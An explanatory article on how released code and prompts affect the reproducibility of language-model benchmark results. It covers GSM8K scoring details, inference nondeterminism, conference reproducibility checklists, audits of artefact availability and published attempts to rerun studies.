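# Code repositories and released prompts in AI research: what they do for the reproducibility of language-model evaluation

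## What has to be known to run a language-model evaluation again?

A code repository is a folder of program files that researchers publish with a paper, usually on a site such as GitHub. In AI research it holds the software that produced the paper's results, and often the data, the settings and the exact text that the researchers sent to a model. Its main scientific use is to let other people check those results. A reader who doubts a number, or wants to compare a new model with an old one on equal terms, can run the code instead of guessing what the researchers did.

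Most published results about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. One of the best known is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, as well as a paper and its companion repository.

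A model's score on a benchmark depends on the questions, how each one is turned into a prompt, how the model is run, and how an answer is extracted from its output. A prompt is the complete text a model receives for one test item, including instructions, examples and formatting. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compare the usual life of a benchmark to a game of telephone, because each team rewrites the test for its own models and details are lost along the way. They urge researchers to publish their prompts, and add that prompts are necessary but not sufficient for an exact rerun.

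### Reproducing and replicating

An artefact is anything that researchers release with a paper so that others can check the work, such as code, prompts, data or model outputs. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that awards badges for artefacts, counts as artefacts both the digital objects that authors create for a study and those that the study generates. Both the program that collects a model's answers and the log of those answers are therefore artefacts.

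The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards similar badges. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproducible if "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", which for a language-model score means running the authors' repository. A result is replicable if an independent group can obtain it with artefacts the group has built entirely by itself, which here means writing new prompts and code from the description in the paper.

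ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match the rest of science but left the old badges as they were, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what "reproduced" means now. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note that research communities define the terms in contradictory ways, and that some writers see no point in separating them. They adopt ACM's definitions but use the words interchangeably, which is reasonable because they were rerunning studies of commercial models. The vendor may have altered those models since the original studies, so even a rerun with the original studies' files does not quite use the same measuring system.

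### The score as a formula

For a benchmark of N questions, the score is the share of items for which the answer found in the model's output equals the reference answer:

```
score = (1/N) × Σ [ extract( model( render(template, examples, item), settings ) ) = reference ]
```

The sum runs over all N items, and the square bracket equals 1 when the equality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

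- **item** is the raw test question, and **reference** is its known answer.
- **template** is the prompt template, the fixed text with slots into which each item goes.
- **examples** are the few-shot examples, solved examples that stand in the prompt before the test question. There may be none.
- **render** is the code that fills the slots. For a chat model it also applies the chat template, a rule shipped with the model that wraps messages in the special markers the model saw in training. The result is the prompt.
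- **model** covers both the trained weights and the inference engine, the software that executes the model and produces its output. The weights may belong to a chat model or to a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no training in following instructions.
- **settings** are the decoding settings: how the engine picks each next word, how long the output may run, and what makes it stop.
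- **extract** is the answer extractor, the code that picks the final answer out of the output.

This is one scoring path, meaning one way for an output to become a score. Multiple-choice tests offer another, in which the model generates nothing and the software compares the probabilities of the answer options. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) describes a common version. For each option *a* with *L* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the software computes

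```
(1/L) × Σ log P( token t of a | prompt, earlier tokens of a )
```

and selects the option with the highest value. Dividing by *L* keeps long options from losing merely because they are long.

Few teams write all this from scratch. An evaluation harness is shared software that runs many benchmarks on many models with stored templates and scoring rules. Biderman and colleagues develop the LM Evaluation Harness, which covers more than 60 benchmarks and works with several inference engines. They publish its prompts with version numbers.

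### One question from raw text to score

The second item in a user's copy of the GSM8K test set on Hugging Face is about a robe made from two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, and asks for the total number of bolts. The reference solution calculates one bolt of white fiber, adds it to the two blue ones, and ends with the line `#### 3`. Four hash signs mark the final answer throughout the dataset. Code from Oumi, a toolkit for training models, extracts the number after the hash signs and deletes any commas, which leaves the reference answer `3`.

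**The filled template.** *Your first task*, a tutorial for the LM Evaluation Harness, gives the template `Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:`, where `\n` stands for a line break. With the robe question in the slot (shortened here by the dots), it becomes:

```
Question: A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber … How many bolts in total does it take?
Answer:
```

For a base model this is the finished prompt. The model continues the text, and the likeliest thing to follow "Answer:" is an answer.

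**The chat template.** For a chat model, the software first stores those two lines as a message with the role "user". The chat template then turns the message into one long string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the two lines, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the model's turn. "Answer:" is therefore no longer the last text before the output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of inference engines, treats this step as a separate hazard. The researchers applied the chat template outside the engines because each engine might otherwise format the message differently.

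**The output.** Suppose the model writes:

```
Half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3.
#### 3
```

**The extracted answer and the score.** XTuner, another training toolkit, has an extractor with two modes. The "strict" mode accepts only a number after the four hash signs. The "flexible" mode takes the last number in the text. Both return `3` here, which matches the reference, so the item scores 1 and adds 1/1,319, or about 0.08 percentage points, to the total.

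But nothing in this template asks for hash signs, and a model that has seen no examples has little reason to write them. It might just as well produce:

```
The robe takes 3 bolts in total: 2 of blue and 1 of white.
```

The strict mode now finds nothing and the flexible mode returns `1`, so a correct answer scores 0 in both. The tutorial's own task file specifies no extractor and requires an exact match with the dataset's answer field, which holds the entire worked solution. As printed, it would reject any output whose working differed from the reference by a word. It is only a teaching example, but the template and the name of the metric both look complete.

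The stop rule also matters. The tutorial's file ends the output at the first blank line, so if a model leaves a blank line between its working and its answer, the output is cut off before the answer. A different harness, whose log is on Hugging Face, stops at the word "Question:", which keeps the model from inventing another question. One entry in that log is an ordinary failure on a problem about typing speed, where the reference answer is 52, the extracted answer is 34, and the score is 0.

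A published run can give much of this information in a few lines. The *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page from the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, gives a harness command that turns on the chat template and supplies five few-shot examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The results table lists the extractor ("flexible-extract") and a GSM8K score of 0.7286 ± 0.0122. This is far more than most readers get, but the command does not run as printed because it misspells an option and a variable. The table also includes a benchmark that the command does not request.

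### What "zero-shot" leaves open

Papers often describe the whole procedure in a sentence such as "we evaluate the model zero-shot", which means that the prompt contains no few-shot examples. This fixes one argument of the formula and leaves the rest unspecified.

| Step | Still open after "zero-shot" |
|---|---|
| Test items | The full test set or a sample, and which sample |
| Prompt template | Wording, line breaks, any instruction to reason, the required answer format |
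| Chat template | Whether the software applied one, which version, and any system message (standing instructions placed before the question) |
| Model and engine | Exact model version, numerical precision, engine and its version |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, random seed, maximum length, stop rule |
| Scoring path | Generated text, or probabilities of the answer options |
| Answer extractor | Where it looks, how it treats commas and units, what it does when it finds nothing |
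| Averaging | Over all questions, or first within each subject and then across subjects |

The template row alone covers many different prompts. The GSM8K template of EvalScope, another harness, puts the question first, then adds "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". This is a reasoning-format template, one that tells a model to write out its reasoning and mark its final answer in a set way, for example with think tags or a boxed answer. One user's copy of the dataset on Hugging Face asks the model to think step by step and put the answer after four hash signs. Both templates are zero-shot, as is the bare "Question: … Answer:" template.

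Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's score when the template changes but the task does not. Biderman and colleagues found gaps of more than 20 percentage points between two common prompt styles for some models. Template drift is a change in the template, over time or between copies, while the results keep the same benchmark name. It can happen without anyone announcing it.

A fuller description can be short. In one paragraph, the appendix of *There Is No Neutral Harness* gives the engine, the graphics processors (GPUs), a temperature of 0, a seed of 1234 and a limit of eight new tokens. That limit is sensible because the expected answer is a single letter or digit. On the robe question, it would cut the model off in the middle of its first line of working, though "zero-shot" would describe both experiments equally well.

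### Why a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same output

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The engine converts these scores into probabilities and may then use them to draw the next token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process in detail. The temperature *T* controls how random the draw is, since the probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token. At 0, the engine always takes that token, which is known as greedy decoding, and the random seed has no effect.

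The remaining source of variation is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He, gives a simple example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. An engine processes many prompts together in a batch, and the batch size influences the order in which the GPU adds numbers. On a shared server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

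The same calculation on the same batch gives identical bits every time, so He rejects the popular alternative explanation that blames parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports He's conclusion with controls that ran identical sequences alone twice, in which no token choice changed.

Tiny differences change the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps, with sequences run one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all of them near-ties. Each changed token alters the context for everything after it, and if the steps were independent, a 300-token solution would have a more than 40% chance of at least one change. In their GSM8K test, which used a coarser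 number format, 53.8% of outputs differed between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy.

In the Thinking Machines experiment, a large Qwen model running at temperature 0 received the same request 1,000 times, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

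Engineers can remove the effect, but doing so takes more time or memory. With GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but in a separate speed test a workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar mode in the SGLang engine. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with 32-bit numbers, which need roughly twice the memory and computation of 16-bit ones. *The Silent Hyperparameter* ran one prompt at a time. These options are only open to people who run the model themselves, because a researcher who sends prompts to a company's server usually controls neither the batch nor the number format.

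A quick check can also miss these differences. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, they disappeared at a sequence length of 512 tokens for every batch size tried, but reappeared at 384 tokens for batches of 8 and 16. *There Is No Neutral Harness* describes greedy decoding as deterministic given the weights, which is strictly true only if the batches and GPU routines also stay fixed. This probably had little effect, because the outputs were at most eight tokens long.

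### The same text, the same score, or the same conclusion

Since identical output is so hard to guarantee, it matters what a rerun is for.

A rerun can aim to reproduce the same text, token for token, which is the right standard for tracing a software bug or auditing a particular answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, lists what a record would need for this: exact versions of the model, chat template, engine and drivers, the GPU type, the batch policy and the state of the engine's cache, among other things. Verma writes that the text can still differ even when all of these match.

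A more common aim is to get the same score within error, which can be possible even when much of the output text differs. Verma tested this by switching prefix caching on and off. This feature saves an engine from recomputing the opening of a prompt it has already processed. Across three models and five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, the switch changed the text of 34–47% of outputs, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1% and 2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. This evidence comes from one benchmark with short numerical answers, and scores may change more on tasks with longer or less clear-cut answers.

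"Within error" can refer to at least two kinds of error. The ± 0.0122 beside vLLM's GSM8K score is a standard error, and the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/N), with p = 0.7286 and N = 1,319, gives the same figure. Biderman and colleagues explain that this kind of error shows how far the score might move with a fresh set of similar questions. A rerun uses the same questions, so its score should normally be much closer to the original. A rerun score of 71% would fall within two standard errors of the original, but it would mean about 24 fewer correct answers on identical questions, which is a reason to look for a difference in the set-up before attributing the drop to chance. The spread across repeated runs is a better measure of whether a rerun agrees with the original. Angermeir and colleagues use it by rerunning published studies several times and checking whether the original value falls inside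 a 95% interval from their own runs.

The third aim is to reach the same conclusion, such as that one model beats another or that a training method helps. A conclusion can hold even when scores change, for instance if a new template lowers two models' scores by three points each and leaves their order intact. It can also be wrong even when every score is reproducible. Biderman and colleagues give an example involving GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model trained on a dataset called the Pile. It performs at about chance on some multiple-choice tests when the prompt lists lettered options, and much better when the software instead scores each option as a continuation of the question. They write that if the lettered style had been standard at the time, researchers could plausibly have concluded that the dataset was worthless. Anyone who reran the evaluation with the same prompts would have got the same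 near-chance score and taken it as confirmation.

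## How much code and how many prompts do papers release?

In 2019, the big machine-learning conferences began pressing authors to release their code. Several teams have since counted how many papers do so, but counts of papers that release their prompts are much rarer.

### How code release became expected

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, started a reproducibility programme in 2019 under Joelle Pineau. Its best-known part was a checklist that authors filled in when they submitted a paper. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, report that ICML introduced a similar checklist in 2020, AAAI made one compulsory for its 2021 conference, and ICLR began urging authors to add a reproducibility statement at about the same time. In 2021 NeurIPS expanded its checklist to cover ethics and social impact, and acknowledged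 taking some wording verbatim from the earlier reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021).

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) adopted similar checklists. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several of them, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. These checklists encouraged code release but did not require it for publication. In 2021, NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* only recommended that the final version of a paper include a link to source code with all its dependencies (the other software it needs).

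Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to their repositories, gave authors a more practical standard. Its guidelines, *releasing research code*, drew on an analysis of more than 200 repositories, and NeurIPS recommended them in 2020. Their completeness checklist covers dependencies, training code, evaluation code and a file of instructions. It doesn't cover prompts, which is understandable because most papers trained their own models when it was written. Papers with Code closed in 2025, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook still refers authors to the guidelines for details.

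The main software engineering conferences, including ICSE, FSE and ASE, have committees that inspect artefacts and award badges under the ACM scheme, which dates from 2016. An "Available" badge means that the artefact is in a stable public archive, "Functional" means that reviewers could run it, and "Reusable" means that it is also well documented and easy to adapt. Siddiq and colleagues surveyed 28 publication venues and found no such badges at the machine-learning and NLP conferences, which rely on authors' checklist answers.

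### What the current NeurIPS checklist asks

Question 4 of the checklist in the current author instructions from NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to state whether their papers "fully disclose all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results", as far as this affects the main claims, "regardless of whether the code and data are provided or not". A paper can therefore satisfy the question without releasing code, for example by describing a new model design in full or giving detailed instructions.

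Question 5 deals with code and data separately. "No" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers may not reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. However, a paper submitted without the checklist is rejected before review. Authors justify each answer in one or two sentences, usually by pointing to the relevant part of the paper.

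None of the 16 questions mentions prompts, though question 14 asks whether a study with human participants includes the full text of their instructions. Authors can still choose to release their prompts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) cites exact prompts and settings in an appendix to justify its answer to question 4, and a public repository to justify its answer to question 5. A team that had only paraphrased its prompts could also answer "yes" to question 4 if it considered the paraphrase sufficient.

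### How many papers link to code

The largest count, by Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, covers every paper published at five major NLP conferences from 2016 to early summer 2022, nearly 16,000 in all. Three of the conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) had introduced reproducibility guidelines for authors, while LREC and COLING had not formally done so. The share of papers with code rose over the period and was highest at the three conferences with guidelines. The number of papers with code jumped noticeably at EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2021. At EMNLP 2021, a little over half of accepted papers linked to a repository (723 of more than 1,300).

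Arvan and colleagues conclude that promoting reproducibility during submission leads to more released code. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence is weaker than that from a before-and-after experiment. Sharing code was becoming more common across computer science in those years, and the five conferences attract different kinds of work. LREC papers, for example, are mainly about language data and may have less code to share. The count also leaves out code that researchers put online without adding the link to the conference's records.

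The best figures for research that uses language models come from software engineering. Siddiq and colleagues examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied these models to tasks like writing, testing and repairing programs. They took 394 from an earlier literature review and added 246 from recent editions of ICSE, FSE and ASE. Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers of artefacts, read each paper, opened its repository and recorded defects in seven categories.

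| Category of defect | Typical example | Share of the 640 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | No licence, or reliance on a closed commercial model | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code, a dead link or missing scripts | 35.5% |
| Versioning | "Latest" in place of a version number | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing weights, prompt templates or settings | 9.2% |
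| Data | Dataset unavailable or poorly described | 8.0% |
| Documentation | No usable instructions | 3.6% |

Only 85 papers (13.3%) had no defect. That figure makes the field look worse than it is, because a paper could have a defect recorded for using a commercial model such as GPT-4 even if its team published every file. The rate of defects in the code category is more informative. It was 44.1% for papers from 2023, 22.8% for 2024 and 31.4% for 2025. Some of the improvement after 2023 may come from a change in the sample. The later papers are mostly from three leading conferences with artefact committees, while the earlier ones include preprints and papers from a wide range of journals.

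### Missing, incomplete and dead repositories

Siddiq and colleagues checked 477 links to replication material and found 19 (4%) broken or private and 64 (13%) leading to incomplete or non-runnable artefacts. If each link belongs to a different paper, the other 163 papers, about a quarter of the sample, gave no link. The 163 and the 64 add up to exactly the 227 papers in the code category, which suggests that the 64 include the 19 broken or private links. On that reading, missing repositories were much more common than defective ones.

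The rate of dead links was similar in a separate survey. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 692 research papers from ICSE 2023, 2024 and 2025 and found 177 with language-model experiments. Nine of the 177 (5%) had expired links. These papers were less than three years old, so the rate will probably rise as they age.

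A working link can also lead to a repository that contains very little. Arvan and colleagues tried to rerun eight papers drawn at random from the EMNLP 2021 papers that had code, and succeeded with two. Two of the eight repositories had no instructions, list of dependencies or scripts for running the experiments. One of these was a single file of functions that didn't indicate which function produced which result. Eight papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but a survey of links would count both repositories as "code available".

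Files that authors do not control can disappear too. One of the eight papers required a set of pre-trained word representations that could no longer be downloaded. Another used a scoring package whose link to installation instructions was dead. A survey that only checks whether the authors' own repository opens will miss both problems.

### What a badge adds

Badges are meant to ensure that someone other than the authors looks at the artefact, but they are still uncommon in this kind of research. Of the 177 language-model papers from ICSE that Williams and colleagues studied, 18.6% had an "Available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the other ICSE papers from the same years. Authors have to apply for a badge, so the gap does not mean that the language-model papers were less than half as likely to share code. Williams and colleagues interpret it as a sign that researchers in this area apply less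 often.

A badge records an artefact's state on the day it was inspected. Two of the nine papers with expired links had "Available" badges, and one even had a "Reusable" badge.

Siddiq and colleagues found 63 papers with badges, more than half of them from 2025. Of the 34 badged papers from that year, seven (21%) had a code defect, compared with 46 of the 135 without a badge (34%). Versioning defects were more common in badged papers (50%) than in the rest (39%). Of the 17 papers with all three badges, five had a code defect and eight a versioning defect. The groups are small, and authors who apply for badges are probably more careful than average, so the comparison is rough and cannot isolate the effect of the inspection. It does show that a badged artefact can still have missing scripts or unspecified software versions.

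They also write that over 40% of "functional" artefacts from 2024 and 2025 fail within months. Their method does not support a claim this strong, because they describe inspecting repositories and instructions, not running the code. An unspecified version makes a later failure likely but does not prove that one has occurred.

### Decoding settings and other details of a run

A paper can release its code without reporting how the model was run. Williams and colleagues checked whether the 177 ICSE papers reported the "generation configuration", which corresponds to the decoding settings in the score formula. Half of them (50.3%) did, and the share rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025.

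Some of this is probably better reporting, but the models also changed. In 2023 the most popular model was CodeBERT, which researchers typically use to classify or compare code. Such studies generate no text, so they have no temperature to report. By 2025 half of the papers used GPT-4, for which settings such as temperature matter.

Siddiq and colleagues studied much the same literature but found that only 88 of their 640 papers (14%) lacked documentation of these settings. One likely reason is that they checked the repository when the paper did not give the settings, which often appear only in the code. They may also have accepted less detail. Because 14% and 50% are so far apart, either figure should be quoted with an explanation of how the papers were counted.

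Papers omit hardware details far more often. In Siddiq and colleagues' sample, 572 of the 640 papers (89%) did not mention hardware.

Papers that evaluate agents have more to disclose. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the software around it (the scaffold) affects the score. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) say their interest in disclosure began with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, they still could not tell which score to cite.

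They then scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four with fixed questions, including GSM8K. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, based on the paper and its repository.

| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Fixed-question benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stop rule and software environment | 0.44 | not scored |
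| Model and decoding settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold field, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent average, which falls to 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite. The overall gap comes from the benchmark, cost and failure fields, and the agent papers did marginally better on model and decoding settings. The cost scores are uneven. MBPP, a fixed-question benchmark, received full marks for reporting its training costs, while SWE-bench, an agent benchmark, received zero because it gave no cost for running the tests, even though it reported the hardware and hours for training a model.

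In this pilot, one person scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say a second rater could reasonably change two or three scores in either direction. One group had only four papers, so this could noticeably change its average. The rater had to score two of the agent papers from an abstract and a repository page, because the web version of the full text failed to load. The finding that every zero was an omission is more robust. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no paper that made a false statement about its methods, so a standard form or an automatic log might fix much of the problem.

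### How many papers release their prompts

Of these studies, only the one by Siddiq and colleagues counts prompts separately. They report that 199 of the 640 papers (31%) did not specify their exact prompt templates.

The count of 199 is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. They define model defects to include missing prompt templates, yet they record model defects in just 59 papers. Perhaps they reserved the label for more serious cases, but they do not explain the difference. By the count of 199, missing prompts are nearly as common as missing or defective code, but anyone who reads only the 9.2% in the main table would conclude that they are a minor problem.

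The right denominator is also unclear. Many of the older papers trained a model such as CodeBERT on labelled examples and had no prompt to publish. The share among studies that used prompts must be higher than 31% if the 199 exclude those papers, but could be lower if the 199 include them. A paper that gave its template may still have omitted the few-shot examples or the chat template, so the remaining 69% did not necessarily release everything a model received.

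The other audits provide less information about prompts. Arvan and colleagues did not look for them. Williams and colleagues recommend that authors archive prompts, along with the reasons for their wording, at a permanent link, but do not count how many did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi treat the system prompt as one item in the scaffold field, where it has little influence on the score. SWE-bench prints its prompt template in an appendix but scored zero in that field. AgentBench also prints its prompts and scored 0.5, losing half a mark because it did not identify its software environment exactly. The fixed-question papers were exempt from the field, so no score covers the prompts for GSM8K.

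### Beyond software engineering

The 31% figure therefore describes one field, and mostly its better-known conferences and journals. Siddiq and colleagues expect reporting to be similar or worse in less selective venues, which is plausible because fewer of them inspect artefacts. The figure is harder to extend to machine learning or NLP. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that page limits are one reason papers at software-engineering conferences leave out details. NeurIPS sets no page limit on technical appendices, so its papers have room to print every prompt, but it has no committee that awards badges for artefacts. None of these audits sampled medicine, which has its own journals and reporting rules.

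Many scores never appear in a conference paper. Companies publish them when they release a model, and independent testers publish them on leaderboards. *EvalCards* (2025) presents case studies of recent model releases in which important details of the evaluation were often inconsistent or missing. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, an online tool, covers 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark, test split and metric. For 78% of them, at least one applicable detail of the set-up is undisclosed, most often the maximum output length (77%) or the decoding settings (76%).

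About 92% of those results come from third parties and the rest from the models' own developers, so the figures mainly describe how outside testers report their work. They are also much worse than either estimate for software-engineering papers, where between 14% and 50% lacked decoding settings. Part of the difference may come from counting results rather than papers, because one large leaderboard that omits its settings can add thousands of incomplete results, while a paper counts once however many scores it contains.

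## Does releasing code and prompts make results reproducible?

Several teams have tried to reproduce the results of published papers. Readable code seems to help considerably, but many repositories are too incomplete to run, and those that do run can give different results from the paper's. There is less evidence about prompts.

### Rerunning studies of commercial models

In the closest test for language-model research, Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun software-engineering studies from 2024. They found 78 papers with language-model experiments at ICSE and added seven from ASE that had ACM badges. Of these 85 papers, they kept only the 69 that used OpenAI's models, so that one set-up would work for all. Eighteen of the 69 seemed at first to have complete and executable code and data, but 13 of those proved unusable. The team ran the other five and reproduced two in part and none in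 full.

Prompts were available more often than working code. Of the 85 papers, 50 reported their prompts or prompt templates. Thirty-five released no code or data, and another 15 released artefacts too incomplete to recover. Only 29 gave the temperature, and eight identified their model just by a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

The team also listed the problems it met in each of the 18 papers that had looked usable. Sorted by outcome, the list looks like this:

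| Problem | 13 papers that dropped out | 5 papers that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files, such as scripts or modules | 6 | 0 |
| Unspecified or conflicting software versions | 4 | 2 |
| Errors in the code, such as file paths that exist only on the authors' computer | 4 | 1 |
| Model withdrawn by its vendor | 3 | 2 |
| Incomplete instructions | 3 | 1 |
| Artefact would not execute | 2 | 0 |
| No error handling, so that one failed request can end a long run | 1 | 1 |
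| Outside service withdrawn | 1 | 0 |

Many papers had more than one problem. Nine of the 13 lacked files or a model. The other four had only faults that an engineer might fix with enough time. The team wanted the attempts to be independent, so it did not ask the original authors for help, and some of the missing files may still exist.

The team compared each published value with the 95% interval from its own reruns. It ran each study up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. It calculated the interval with a Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly reweights the observed results thousands of times to estimate where another result would probably fall.

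| Task in the original study | Published values inside the interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 0 of 2 | Success rate from Python: published 79.9%, reruns 45.6–55.3% |
| Summarising code | None | Score for Java: published 16.96, reruns 18.95–19.63 |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 | Match with the reference at the first attempt: published 11.8%, reruns 7.5–9.2% |
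| Finding security flaws in C and C++ | About two-thirds | Precision: published 75.2%, reruns 53.1–81.5% |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 | One accuracy measure: published 0.881, reruns 0.896–0.902 |

This criterion is easier to meet when results vary more between reruns. In the security study, precision under one prompt ranged from 50% to 82% across the reruns, so a wide range of published values would have passed. In the log-parsing study, some published values failed by a hundredth or less because the reruns hardly varied. The line between "partly reproduced" and "not reproduced" therefore depends partly on how much each measure varies. In the translation study, the gap of about 25 points or more is too large for this variation to matter.

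The code-summarisation study is the clearest case of a changed conclusion. It proposed a way of adding information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this method was still slightly better than the simpler baseline for Java but worse for Python and PHP. The original paper did not name an exact version of GPT-3.5, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and they suspect that it was newer and needed different prompts. The translation study also did not name an exact version of GPT-4. In both cases, the team had working code that built the prompts, but they could not tell whether the original result was fragile or whether they had tested a different model.

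### Rerunning papers that trained their own models

Reruns also fail when no vendor is involved, as with six of the eight EMNLP 2021 papers that Arvan and colleagues tried. The causes included code errors, missing scripts, and files that were no longer available. One program crashed after about an hour, and its authors had not found a solution months later. Another program put the data and the model on different processors, and its authors sent a fix too late for the team to try it.

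Arvan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results at all, so even two successes is a generous count. One success was ReasonBERT, a method for training models to reason over text. One version had a published score of 33.2 on a reading test after training on only 16 examples, but it scored 5.8 in the rerun, the same as the ordinary BERT model it was meant to improve on. A second version fell from 41.3 to 34.8 but was still the best of the models tested. The rerun of the other successful paper came much closer to the published result, with 87.7% accuracy compared with 90.5%, although the team had cut training from 200 passes through the data to one.

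A study of older and more famous papers had better results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could get the data and hardware, spending at most 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared code and data (86%), but five of the 15 that had shared data alone (33%).

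The 86% is much higher than Arvan and colleagues' 25% partly because the team that reported it rewrote missing parts of the code and counted one matching experiment as a partial success. The team did not complete every experiment in any of the six successes with code, and in one of them it completed only one experiment out of ten. Highly cited papers are also more likely than average to contain results that other people have been able to use.

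Comparing 86% with 33% is more informative than looking at either figure alone, because the same team applied the same rules to both groups. But the groups are small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts.

Gundersen and colleagues also report that poor data descriptions mattered, but poor code documentation did not as long as the code was available to read. This finding is weaker because it relies partly on a statistical model that used 20 kinds of problem to predict the outcomes of only 22 papers.

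### Does the code help, or do careful authors release code?

None of these studies randomly assigned which papers would release code. Authors who release code may also run cleaner experiments and describe them better, which would make their results easier to reproduce even without the code.

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to implement 255 papers from scratch, excluding any paper whose code Raff had looked at before succeeding. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). In ACM's terms, these were replications because Raff built new artefacts.

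Raff's success in rebuilding papers from their text had no statistically significant relationship with whether the authors had released code (p = 0.213). Raff never used the released code, so this result does not show that code is useless. It does bear on the selection problem, because if authors who release code generally wrote clearer papers or did sounder work, their papers should have been easier to rebuild. Raff points out that two tendencies could cancel out: some authors who release code care more about reproduction and give more detail, while others leave details out of the paper because readers can find them in the code.

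Raff's result makes it somewhat more likely that the gap in Gundersen and colleagues' study comes from the code itself. But the evidence is not strong, because one person made all the attempts, mostly on methods that interested them, and a non-significant result does not rule out a moderate effect.

Help from authors was much more strongly associated with success. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Replies may have supplied missing details, but they may also have motivated Raff to keep trying, and authors who answer questions may write better papers. If the missing details made the difference, a complete repository should provide many of them without emails.

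Even a successful rerun shows only that the files produce the published number. If an answer extractor marks correct answers as wrong, as in the robe example, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong score. Gundersen and colleagues warn that code may contain errors or may not implement the method in the paper. Raff avoided the authors' code because an implementation written from the text can expose a mismatch between paper and code that a rerun would repeat. Releasing the files does let others find such faults by reading them. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, checked the 221 programming tasks in a published set of prompts before reusing it and removed three because their examples were incomplete or wrong.

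### Trying to match a score without the prompts

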